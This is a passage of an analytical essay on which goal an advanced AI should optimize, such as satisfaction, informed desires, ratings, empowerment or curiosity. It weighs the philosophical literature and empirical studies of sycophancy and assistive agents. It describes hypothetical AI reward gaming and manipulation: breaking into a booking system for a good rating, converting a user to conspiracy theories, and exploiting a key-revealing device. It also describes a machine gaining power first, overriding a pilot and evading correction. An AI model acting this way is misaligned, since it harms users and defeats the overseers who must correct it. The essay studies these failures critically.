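A model trained on survey answers would run into this problem straight away. The labourer and a woman with many more choices might both answer 8 out of 10, and nobody could tell from the answers how either of them came by her standards. Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues that Sumner's conditions lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism. If so, they may be too weak to catch many of the cases he designed them for.

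### Getting what one wants

According to desire-satisfaction theories, a person's well-being depends on whether their desires are fulfilled, whatever the person believes. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorts these theories by which desires count.

The simplest version of the desire-satisfaction theory counts all of a person's desires. Suppose you meet a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly want her to recover. You never meet again, and years later she recovers without your knowing. According to this version, her recovery makes your life go better. Parfit found that implausible and turned to a version that counts only desires about one's own life, which he called the Success Theory.

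Parfit illustrated this with a parent in exile who will never hear from his children again. On the Success Theory, if an avalanche kills one of them, this is terrible for the child but does not make the parent's own life go worse. But if the children's lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, his life has gone worse, even though he never finds out. He wanted to be a successful parent, and he failed. Parfit thought this should hold even if the children's lives go wrong only after the parent's death. Hibbard's recognizer could not detect this failure from the exile's face.

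Some desires about one's own life still seem not to matter. Parfit imagines giving you an addictive drug. Every morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you always have a supply. Neither the desire nor the injection feels good or bad, and the rest of your life continues as before. You would rather not be an addict, but that wish is much weaker than the morning craving. A theory that adds up all your desires about your life implies that addicting you would benefit you. If satisfying the craving counts for 10 and frustrating the wish counts for −3, the addiction adds 7 to your life every day.

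If we ignored desires that people would prefer not to have, we would ignore a person's strong desire for their pain to stop, because they would prefer not to have that desire. Their pain would then not count as bad for them. Parfit suggests counting only *global* desires, which are about one's whole life or a large part of it. If you don't want to live as an addict, addiction makes your life worse, however many injections you get.

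Global desires bring the theory close to life satisfaction. Plant argues that the two are the same view, because the only way to judge how your life is going is to compare it with how you want it to go. The usual objection is that you are satisfied if you think you have what you want, but your desire is fulfilled only if you actually have it. Plant answers that either theory can be based on what you believe or on the facts. Sumner's information condition, for instance, makes satisfaction depend on the facts. The difference still matters for building a machine, because Ruth can report how she judges her life, but somebody has to read her novel to find out whether it is good.

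### What people would want if they knew more

People often want things because of a mistake. A thirsty man may want the glass in front of him without knowing that the water is poisoned. In 1986, Railton and the philosopher James Griffin both developed theories based on informed desires.

In Railton's version, what is good for you is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of you, acting as your adviser, would want you to want. If you are lost, your adviser knows the way and doesn't need a map, but would want you to look for one. One worry is that full information might change the adviser too much. Someone who vividly understood every possible life might find yours too dull to care about. Railton can reply that the adviser has to decide what would be best for a person with your limits and temperament, but this assumes that the adviser still cares how your life goes.

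Griffin counted the desires people form when they properly appreciate what they desire. But if properly appreciating friendship includes seeing that it is good, then its goodness seems to explain the desire, and the theory becomes a list of good things. Griffin partly accepted this. He did not think either desire or value came first, because understanding what something is like and wanting it are hard to separate.

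Both versions have trouble with people who know all the facts and still want something strange. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who spends his life counting blades of grass, and adds that the man knows he could make great discoveries in mathematics instead. Both versions seem to imply that counting grass is best for him if it is what he most wants. Parfit also imagines someone who most wants to cause as much pain as possible without being caught. A common reply is that no real, well-informed person is like this. Parfit finds this reply inadequate because anyone who agrees that such a person would be wrong about his own good has already rejected the theory.

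One can also accept the result. Perhaps counting grass really is best for this man, and our discomfort is about the mathematics he could have done, which other people would have used. This answer seems reasonable for the grass counter, but it is harder to accept for the man who enjoys causing pain.

A theory that works for real people may not be enough for a powerful machine, which could create new kinds of people, including some who would be perfectly happy to count grass. The machine would also have to work out what people would want if they were fully informed, and as Yudkowsky argued with the example of the diamond in the safe, wishes that nobody has yet formed don't show in what people do.

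### Choosing what one would not endorse

Online platforms usually infer what people want from what they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away, though refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine.

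In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. With probability $p$, an item on the platform appeals to the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the deliberate side decides whether to stay. After each item, the deliberate side remains interested with probability $q$ and otherwise gets nothing more from the visit. An item is worth $\bar v$ on average while the interest lasts, and the time it takes would be worth $W$ elsewhere. For a user who decides to visit, the average number of items and their net value to the deliberate side are

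$$\text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The second term in each formula comes from items that the user consumes on impulse after losing interest. They make the visit longer and its value lower. With invented values of $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$, four platforms compare as follows:

| Platform | $p$ | $q$ | Items per visit | Net value |
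|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tempting | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |
| Tempting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| More tempting | 0.95 | 0.90 | 29 | −9 |

People view about the same number of items on the interesting platform as on the tempting one, but they get twenty times as much value from the interesting one. A company that measured only the length of visits could not tell the two platforms apart, even if it wanted to make people happy. On the most tempting platform, users who can foresee the loss stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why people who spend hours on a platform sometimes suddenly delete their accounts.

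The model assumes that the user really wants what their deliberate side prefers. That is plausible for crisps, but a person who plans every hour of the week might be better off giving in to impulse more often.

### Rating an answer highly

A thumbs-up is more deliberate than another minute of scrolling, but people can rate only what they know about. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, imagines asking an AI to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI breaks into the booking system and replaces somebody else's name with yours. You see only the reservation, so you give the AI a thumbs-up.

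Flattery can win high ratings without any such trick, as the GPT-4o update showed. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how flattery affects people, with 2,405 American participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The flattering chatbot made people about 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the three experiments, people nevertheless rated flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and were more likely to want to use it again.

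People who are less willing to apologize aren't necessarily worse off, and some of these participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, so part of the difference may be due to criticism rather than flattery.

A longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), deals with both problems. It followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most of them talked about personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, while the rest had no chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations than those with the neutral one, but were less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time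 with others. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this statistically accounted for part of the drop in satisfaction.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which. When they chose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

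A developer who relied on people's choices, or on their mood after a conversation, would therefore have released the flattering chatbot. But the drop in satisfaction was small, and the researchers had planned that measure as exploratory. The people whose satisfaction fell were not the ones who chose a chatbot, so neither experiment shows anyone choosing flattery and then suffering for it. Some people may benefit from it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that about 10% of the user discussions it analysed were positive about such behaviour. In one, a user credited a chatbot's validation with improving a woman's mental health. The study analysed only what users wrote, so it can't establish whether the improvement was real.

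### Changing the person instead of the world

Contentment, fulfilled desires and high ratings all depend on a person's attitudes, so a machine can increase any of them by changing the attitudes. As a simple picture, let a person's satisfaction be

$$s = a - e,$$

where $a$ is what the person has and $e$ is what the person expects. Giving people one unit more and persuading them to expect one unit less have the same effect on $s$. If persuasion is cheaper, a machine that maximizes $s$ will persuade. Poverty lowers people's expectations without anyone intending it, while this machine would do it on purpose. A machine that counted fulfilled desires could likewise create desires that are easy to fulfil, as Parfit's drug does.

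Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem by letting the reward function change over time. Let $\theta_t$ be a person's state of mind at time $t$, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let $R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$ be how the person in that state rates the machine's action $a_t$. A machine that tries to please people at every moment maximizes

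$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t).$$

In their example, a machine can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob hates the idea and rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each later exposure +100. His ratings add up to zero after two exposures and +100 after three, so a machine that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

The machine could instead keep using Bob's original preferences, much as Hibbard's later design uses the ratings of people as they are now. This protects Bob if the machine learns his preferences before anyone has influenced him. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the machine will work to keep him one, even if he starts to change his mind. Relearning his preferences at intervals may not help, because he will ask for more of the same. Following original preferences can also lead people into lives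 they hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A machine that followed his original wish would make him a poet and keep him one.

Ruth's case is harder, because she could become either of two people, and each would be glad of it. Suppose she has not yet written her novel, and her AI assistant can criticize her drafts and push her to revise them. She will then become an exacting writer who produces a good novel and is never quite happy with it. Or the assistant can gradually persuade her that writing is only for fun. She will then become an easygoing writer who knows that her novels are mediocre and doesn't mind. Each version of Ruth rates each life from 0 to 10:

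| What the assistant does | Ruth today | Exacting Ruth | Easygoing Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes her to revise | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Persuades her to relax | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Leaves her alone | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Pushing Ruth is better by her standards today and by those of the exacting Ruth, but persuading her to relax is better by the standards of the easygoing Ruth. If the person who would live each life rates it, relaxing scores 9 and pushing scores 6. Averaging the ratings of all three Ruths gives a tie, at 5 each. The easygoing Ruth is well informed about her novels and would pass that part of Sumner's test, so the problem isn't lying.

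Parfit considered a smaller choice of this kind, between going to a party and staying home to read *King Lear*. You would be glad of either choice afterwards, so he suggested comparing how glad each would make you. That seems sensible for one evening, but for Ruth it favours relaxing, and an assistant that followed the rule would have a reason to turn her into whichever person is easiest to delight.

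Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose preferences count, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the machine too cautious to be useful. The most cautious allows a policy only if every possible version of the person finds it at least as good as doing nothing. This rules out pushing Ruth, because the easygoing Ruth rates it 2, below her 5 for being left alone. It also rules out persuading her to relax, because the other two versions of Ruth rate that below being left alone. The assistant must therefore leave her alone, although Ruth today would like its help.

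We can't tell from the ratings alone which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same ratings can make the influence seem desirable. Bob's −100 followed by +100 could also describe a boy who hates his first piano lessons and later loves to play. Because the later satisfaction would be the same in both cases, we would have to look at how each influence changed the person to tell the piano teacher from the conspiracy machine, as Sumner's autonomy condition requires.

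## Empowerment as the target

A machine that aims to satisfy people can raise its score by changing what they want. If it aimed instead to increase how much people can do, it would gain nothing by lowering their hopes, because its score would not depend on those hopes. It also would not need to find out what people want. Cannell preferred this target, which he called empowerment, to happiness. The term comes from research on simulated creatures, where it has an exact definition.

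### Counting options in bits

Sugar keeps a bacterium alive, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, noticed that all three give a creature more options, and looked for a single way to measure this. Counting the available actions is not enough, since two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. So they used a measure from information theory, treating a creature's actions as the message sent and what happens afterwards as the signal received.

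Let $A$ be the next $n$ actions and $S$ the state that follows them. The *mutual information* between the two is

$$I(A;S) = \sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{p(s)},$$

which measures, in bits, how much the result reveals about what the creature did. Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all possible ways $p(a)$ of choosing the actions:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

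The maximum in the definition of empowerment is used to score a situation, not to predict behaviour. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that even a creature that seeks empowerment does not choose its actions in the way that achieves this maximum.

Suppose a person on a grid can stay put or step in one of four directions. In an open cell, these five actions lead to five places, so empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. In a corner, two of the steps run into walls, which leaves three places and $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. A person locked in a single cell has zero bits of empowerment. Each doubling of the number of places adds one bit.

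Noise reduces empowerment. If each action has its intended result 80% of the time and otherwise leads to one of the other four results at random, empowerment in the open cell falls from 2.32 bits to 1.20, which is lower than in a corner without noise. If all five results are equally likely whatever the person does, empowerment is zero, even though the person still ends up in many different places.

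Looking further ahead increases it. On a board with two walls that meet in a corner and no other limits, the numbers are:

| Steps ahead | Far from the walls | In the corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |
| 10 | 221 cells, 7.79 bits | 66 cells, 6.04 bits |

In a closed room of five by five cells, eight steps are enough to get from any cell to any other, so over that horizon the corner is as good as the centre. Over a long horizon, a temporary obstacle hardly matters, but a permanent loss does, such as a door that locks for good.

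Klyubin and colleagues originally defined $S$ as what the creature senses, so that power it could never notice would not count. But under this definition, a mirror gives the creature a lot of empowerment, because every movement changes the reflection it sees. Cannell and many later researchers define $S$ as the state of the world instead.

### Cannell's argument

People with very different goals need many of the same things. A poet, a missionary and a stamp collector all do better with good health, money, knowledge and time. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence* and usually cite it as a danger, since a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to seek power. But in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell argues that if power helps with nearly every goal, a machine can help people by giving them power, and "does not need to learn a detailed accurate model of our values".

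Targeting empowerment would avoid several problems with targeting happiness. The machine would need no labelled faces and have no raters to please. It would not fill the world with molecular smileys or patients kept on euphoride for life, because neither have any power. The machine would also try to keep people alive, because a person about to die can influence almost nothing.

Cannell gives the idea a rough mathematical form. Let $V(w_t)$ be the value that a person puts on the state of the world at time $t$, and $P(w_t)$ the person's power in that state. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the two ways of scoring a plan are

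$$\sum_t \gamma^t V(w_t) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_t \gamma^t P(w_t).$$

A benefit ten years away counts for 35% of the same benefit today if $\gamma = 0.9$ per year, and for 90% if $\gamma = 0.99$. Cannell claims that as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the plans that maximize power become about the same as the plans that maximize value, for a wide range of values. He concludes that empowerment is the proxy least open to over-optimization, because as a search becomes more powerful, other proxies diverge from what people want, while the plans for nearly all goals converge on gaining power.

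He concedes that the argument covers only the long term. A good meal eaten alone, for example, is pleasant but adds nothing to anyone's power. He would therefore have the machine learn people's values for the short term and use empowerment for the long term, which explains the "almost" in his title.

But plans for different goals resemble each other mainly at the beginning. The poet and the missionary may both start by saving money, but later the poet quits her job to write and the missionary gives the money away. Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that a machine designed to increase his power would have him accumulate resources and never spend them. He compared this to rivers running into an ocean, where nobody can tell which river the water came from.

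A calculation shows how this happens in the limit that Cannell relies on. Suppose savings grow by 5% a year and enjoyment is proportional to the money spent. A pound saved for $t$ years and then spent is worth $(1.05\gamma)^t$ today. If $\gamma = 0.94$, this value shrinks as $t$ grows, so the person should spend now. If $\gamma = 0.97$, it grows, so waiting another year is always better and the money is never spent. A machine that scores power would rate this second plan highly, though the person never enjoys the money.

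Cannell replied that a designer could match the machine's discount rate to people's own, and that much spending only exchanges one kind of power for another, as when money spent on an evening with friends strengthens the friendships. The second point is true of some spending, but choosing the discount rate means deciding how much of their lives people should spend preparing for the rest, and the machine was supposed to work without that information.

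### Helpers that do not guess the goal

On a small scale, the idea works surprisingly well. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, simulated a person boxed in by heavy blocks on a grid. A helper could move the blocks but did not know where the person was going. Some helpers guessed the goal from the person's movements. Another moved the blocks so as to increase the number of different situations that could follow. These are the results when four blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid:

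| Helper | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Considers two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Considers two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Considers every cell a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Increases a cheap estimate of empowerment | 100% | 6.71 |

The helpers that guessed the goal failed when they put a block on top of it. The person then stood next to it and waited, which gave the helpers no further clue. The empowering helper was slower but never made that mistake. Knowing the goal is still better when the knowledge is reliable, as Du and colleagues acknowledge.

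The researchers then tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a difficult computer game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot that could not see the flags shared the controls. Each person played 50 games with an ordinary copilot, which was rewarded for successful landings, and 50 with one that also received a bonus for empowerment. With the bonus, the success rate rose from 17% to 33%. The second copilot kept the craft steadier, and people said it made parts of the game easier. They also rated their control over the craft higher, at 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions asked.

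The bonus was a rough estimate of empowerment. The computer simulated ten random flights and measured how widely their end points were spread, but a wider spread can mean less choice. Two end points at 0 and 10 have a variance of 25, while eleven evenly spaced from 0 to 10 have a variance of 10, even though the eleven offer 3.46 bits of choice rather than 1. Gusts that threw the craft about would also increase the spread while reducing the pilot's control. Du and colleagues assumed that noise was low and the same everywhere. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), which summarizes the referees' opinions, lists that assumption and the simple test settings among the paper's limitations.

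*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) presents a method intended for larger problems. It replaces the maximum in the definition with *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between actions and later states when people behave as they actually do. A neural network can learn this from experience. On the grid with two blocks, the new helper did about as well as the earlier method. With more blocks, it did much better, and the earlier method did worse than a helper that moved at random.

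They also used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In the most cramped kitchen, their helper scored 91, compared with 69 for a random helper, 39 for one that tried to infer the cook's goals, and 5 for one using Du and colleagues' method. A computer model trained to imitate human players, rather than a person, played the human cook.

A woman who has lunch at the same café every day, and would do so wherever else she could go, has zero effective empowerment at lunchtime, even if every restaurant in town is open to her. She always takes the same action in that situation, so her action carries no information. A helper could raise her effective empowerment by making her less predictable. The original definition of empowerment avoids this problem because it counts what she could do.

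Myers and colleagues also proved a result that supports part of Cannell's argument. Let $E$ be effective empowerment, $J$ the reward that people achieve on average over all the goals they might have, and $k$ how reliably they choose the better option. When the horizon is long enough,

$$\sqrt{E} \le \frac{k}{e}\,J,$$

where $e$ is about 2.72. More empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. The proof assumes that people can eventually reach any state of the world and that their goals are spread evenly over all of those states. Real goals are not spread like that. Hardly anyone wants most of the possible arrangements of a kitchen, and a helper can improve the average over every conceivable goal while getting in the way of the few goals that people have.

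Coding assistants often start with a useful suggestion and then continue into code the programmer did not want. In the experiment closest to everyday use, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*) trained an assistant to write the predictable part and then stop, leaving the next decision to the programmer. They cut existing programs off at random points and had a language model estimate the probability of what the human author wrote next. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90% and 40%. The running product is 95%, 86%, 77% and then 31%, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop.

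In a study of 18 programmers, 14 (78%) preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, people accepted them 31% more often, and they later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In tests with a simulated programmer, this training method raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% compared with ordinary training on the same kind of text. The human study is small, but its measures agree.

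These results are good evidence for a helper that stops at the right time, but weaker evidence for empowerment as a goal. The assistant imitates the predictable parts of programs that people have already written. It does not search for the suggestion that it estimates would let the programmer do the most afterward. That is probably one reason it is safe, but it also means the experiment does not test what happens when a machine increases empowerment as much as it can.

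### Options that nobody wants

The formula counts futures regardless of whether they are worth having. A shop with 1,008 kinds of breakfast cereal gives a customer nearly 10 bits of choice, while the freedom to leave a marriage or stay in it is one bit. A machine that maximized bits over the next hour would stock the shop and might neglect the freedom to leave the marriage. A longer horizon helps, because leaving a marriage opens up many later choices, but the machine would still value those choices by how many there are.

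Klyubin and colleagues described such a case themselves. A creature that lives in total darkness has no use for eyes, and empowerment would favour losing them if keeping them used up resources. But if the creature can also produce a flash of light, empowerment favours keeping both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

A commenter on Cannell's essay gave an extreme example of this, in which a machine forces someone to sit at a box with buttons, encrypts the sequence of presses, and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. With two buttons and 100 presses, there are $2^{100}$ possible futures, so the person has 100 bits of empowerment. But nobody could work out which presses lead to a good future, so the person would have no more real control than someone throwing dice.

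One way to exclude the box is to count only the control that people know they have. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes *objective* empowerment, calculated from how the world really works, from *subjective* empowerment, based on how the agent believes it works. Someone who thinks the box is random has no subjective empowerment. But a machine could raise subjective empowerment by lying. Ruth, whose chatbot told her her bad novel was brilliant, may believe she can publish it wherever she likes. Control is useful to her only if it is real and she knows she has it.

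Cannell recognized a related difficulty. Certain strings of characters would give anyone who typed them today control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Nobody can find the right string, but the formula treats the money almost as if it were already theirs. He would therefore count only the actions that a person could realistically work out. This is a sensible repair, and it should also exclude most of the futures that the box offers. But it requires a good model of how people think, which is part of what the machine was meant to do without.

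### People who want fewer options

People often give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. They say that a helper should not stop people from having children, but nothing in their formula prevents a helper from doing so. Other examples, from the comments on Cannell's essay, are tourists who go down in a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. A smoker who asks a friend to hide his cigarettes wants to be less able to smoke tonight.

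Lunar Lander shows the same conflict on a small scale. When Du and colleagues made the bonus for empowerment too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. The pilot wanted to land, but landing would have ended the craft's ability to go almost anywhere.

Cannell thought the game was too short. In a real mission the fuel would run out, hovering would end in a crash, and a machine that looked further ahead would land safely so that the pilot could live for years afterwards. He is right about the fuel, but the machine would then choose the landing site that left the pilot with the most options, which might not be the one between the flags. The commenter who had raised the example replied that empowerment was not safe to maximize, since a good result depended on getting the horizon and the weight right.

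The hardest case is a person who wants to die. Death reduces empowerment to nothing, so the machine would always prevent it. Cannell considered this a point in favour of his proposal. He argued that such wishes come from suffering, that most people would rather end the suffering than die, and that a machine which understood our values would also prevent suicide. That is a strong reply for people in a crisis, but the commenter who raised the problem had imagined someone who has lived happily for 500 years and calmly decides that is enough. She thought a machine should not overrule that person, and more generally that it should do nothing to people without their consent.

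Consent is a different principle from empowerment. A machine that followed consent would let the couple have their child and the protesters tie themselves to the tree, although both choices reduce the empowerment score. It would need to understand what people mean when they agree to something.

### Whose power

Each experiment has one person to help, but giving one person more power can leave another with less. Suppose a machine can give Ann and Ben eight options each, or give Ann 128 and Ben one. In bits, they have 3 each in the first case, and 7 and 0 in the second. A machine that maximizes the sum would leave Ben with no choice, because the total is 7 bits in the second case and 6 in the first.

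The extra weight that Hibbard's 2014 formula gave to low ratings would help here too. If the machine adds up the square root of each person's bits, the first plan scores 3.46 and the second 2.65, so Ben keeps his options. But if the machine could give Ann more than 4,096 options, or 12 bits, it would again sacrifice Ben's. Judging each plan by the person with the least power would protect Ben no matter how many options Ann could gain otherwise. But it would also give the machine no reason to help Ann, even when helping her took nothing from Ben.

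Power is also harder to add up than happiness because much of it is power over other people. Cannell mentions this when explaining that people seek status because much of their ability to shape the future depends on what others do. If Ann can give Ben orders, she can bring about the things he is able to do. But Ann has this power only because Ben has to obey her, whereas one person can be happy without making anyone else less happy.

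Cannell suggested that the machine might treat humanity as a single agent and maximize what everyone could do together, though he wasn't sure it would work. That would remove the conflict between Ann and Ben from the calculation without settling it. A population that obeys one ruler can do as much together as a population that governs itself, and perhaps more, so the score would not favour democracy over dictatorship.

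The choice of whom to count also affects who comes into existence. Cannell accepts that a machine serving a fixed group of people might try to end reproduction. He also finds it plausible that a machine serving humanity would want people to move their minds into computers and would let the biological population shrink. He sees this as a continuation of present trends, but many people would reject the target because of it. Myers and colleagues also warn that changing the sign of the score produces a machine that minimizes a chosen person's power, and that somebody might use it against political opponents.

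### The machine's power comes first

Cannell expects a machine that wants to empower humanity to begin by empowering itself, because a more powerful machine can give people more. He admits that this is probably bad news. For a long time, its plans would look much like those of a machine that wanted power only for itself, so people could not tell the two apart from the machines' words or actions. He hopes that researchers will be able to test such machines in simulated worlds and examine their internal workings.

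Hibbard's plan has the same weakness, since a machine that wanted to make people smile would also have a reason to gain power first. But empowerment is supposed to leave people in control, and they would first have to lose some control to the machine. If the machine's idea of human power is slightly wrong, people may discover this only after they can no longer correct it. Cannell thought that a machine needs to accept correction only if it did not start with the right goal, but nobody would know beforehand whether it had.

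No one can calculate empowerment exactly for a person in the real world, so a great deal depends on the approximation. One commenter said that his concept of empowerment was not robust, and that he had no idea how somebody would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. A machine that learned the concept from ordinary examples of people helping each other might likewise not know how to empower people in a very different future.

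Cannell answers that a selfish machine would face the same difficulty, because it too must estimate power, so any machine capable enough to be dangerous will have solved it. This seems to overlook a difference between estimating its own power and estimating ours. A machine that misjudges its own power will fail at things it tries to do and can learn from the failures. If it misjudges our power, we are the ones who fail, and the machine may see no error in its own results. Armstrong made a similar point about mistakes over values.

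A machine could also raise people's measured power by changing their minds. The commenter with the turtle compared two options. The machine could gather resources on Monday and hand them to someone on Tuesday, or it could spend Monday brainwashing that person into craving power, so that they gather resources for themselves from Tuesday on. He could not see how the formula would favour the first. Cannell thought a superhuman machine would find it easier to produce the wealth itself. That removes one motive for brainwashing, but the person might still spend the wealth, and a machine aiming to preserve it would have a reason to discourage the spending.

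### Is freedom good in itself?

John Locke imagined a man carried asleep into a locked room. He wakes to find someone he has longed to talk to, and he gladly stays without trying the door. If freedom is good only for what people use it to get, he loses nothing by being locked in. But if freedom is good in itself, he is worse off than a man who has the same conversation in an unlocked room, even if neither tries to leave.

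A hedonist, or someone who thinks a life goes well when people get what they want, can still value freedom highly. People usually know better than a machine what suits them, and their wishes change in ways no one foresees. They also feel better when they have control. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes studies in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when it was high. It also cites the psychologist Martin Seligman's idea of *learned helplessness*, the harm to mental health that can follow when people find nothing they do makes a difference. The students Benjamin and colleagues studied also gave control over their lives a little weight beyond the happiness they expected from it.

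On this view, Cannell's argument is partly right. Giving people power is useful when one does not know their goals. But it is useful because they will use it up to pursue their goals, so a machine should not try to keep their power as high as possible after they have decided what to do.

People can value freedom for its own sake without wanting to maximize it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people develop judgement and character by making their own choices rather than letting others plan their lives. This supports letting people choose, including choices that limit their later options, but it doesn't justify giving them as many options as possible or stopping them from having children to keep their options open. The capability approach in economics and philosophy, which judges a life by what the person is able to do and be, also requires deciding which abilities matter.

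Autonomy also concerns how people come to want what they want, which the formula leaves out. Ratings of satisfaction could not settle whether Ruth's assistant should push her to revise or persuade her to relax. Empowerment favors pushing her to revise, because if she learns to write well she can produce both good and bad novels, whereas if she relaxes she can produce only bad ones. But the machine would push her even if she hated every hour of it, and it would drop novels altogether if accountancy gave her more options. If Ruth would have the same skills either way, it would score persuading her and leaving her alone equally, although Sumner's autonomy condition was meant to guard against such persuasion.

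There may also be a limit to how much power is compatible with learning from other people. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) reports a talk by the researcher David Abel, who defined *plasticity*, the mirror image of empowerment, as how much the world influences an agent. He proved that no agent can maximize both at once. The proof concerns abstract agents, but people face a similar tension. Someone whom no friend, book or child could influence might have more control over the future, but most of us would not want to be that person.

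## Fun as the target

People still have to do something with their days, however many options they have. Perhaps a good future is one in which they have fun, in the demanding sense of really doing something that is challenging, new to them and absorbing. Learning to juggle qualifies, but a warm bath doesn't, though it is pleasant. Neither does the pill that would have given Yudkowsky the joy of discovery without doing the science.

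### A formula for curiosity

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked since 1990 on machines that explore out of curiosity, and he thinks the same principle explains why people enjoy jokes, music and science. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he argues that something is interesting while we are still learning to compress it. Compressing a record means storing it in fewer bits by using a pattern. Newton's law of gravity, for example, lets us replace long records of falling apples with one short rule and a few details about each apple.

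Let $h_{t+1}$ be everything an agent has observed up to step $t+1$, and let $C(p, h)$ be the number of bits that a program $p$ needs to store the history $h$. If the agent's program is $p_t$ before it learns and $p_{t+1}$ afterwards, the reward is

$$r_{t+1} = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1}).$$

If a history takes 1,000 bits to store and a newly discovered pattern reduces this to 900, the reward is 100. The old and new compression programs must compress the same history, because otherwise the bits needed for new observations could hide the improvement.

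An agent in a dark room soon has nothing left to learn, so it gets no reward. An agent watching white noise also gets no reward, because 1,000 random bits still take 1,000 bits to store however long it studies them. Schmidhuber's earliest version rewarded a machine for making wrong predictions, on the assumption that errors are opportunities to learn, so the machine could keep watching the noise forever. From 1991 he instead rewarded improvement in its predictions.

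The theory fits some familiar experiences. A song bores us if we have just heard it ten times or if it is too strange to follow, but we enjoy one whose pattern we are beginning to hear. Schmidhuber learned to juggle three balls after the age of 25. He kept them up for one second at first, then two, then four, and noticed in the mirror that he grinned idiotically whenever he improved. His daughter later grinned the same way when she first stood up.

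These are anecdotes, and Schmidhuber proposed an experiment to test them, in which people would learn to predict a sequence of events and report how rewarding it felt. According to the theory, it should feel most rewarding when their predictions are improving fastest. In the theory's current form, presented in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), interestingness is a guess about how much progress is still to come, since an agent has to choose what to study before it knows what it will learn.

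### The device that reveals its own key

Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. By Yudkowsky's account, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI because it would lead the machine to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the machine could make much more compression progress with a device that encrypts a very simple stream of data and then reveals the key.

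Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a random 256-bit key. The result looks like noise, so the machine needs about a million bits to store it. Once the device reveals the key, the machine needs to store only the key, a short program for the cipher and an instruction to write a million zeros. Its reward is nearly a million bits, compared with 100 for the pattern in the earlier example. The device can then repeat the process with a new key. The machine would have no reason to do science when it could get much more reward this way.

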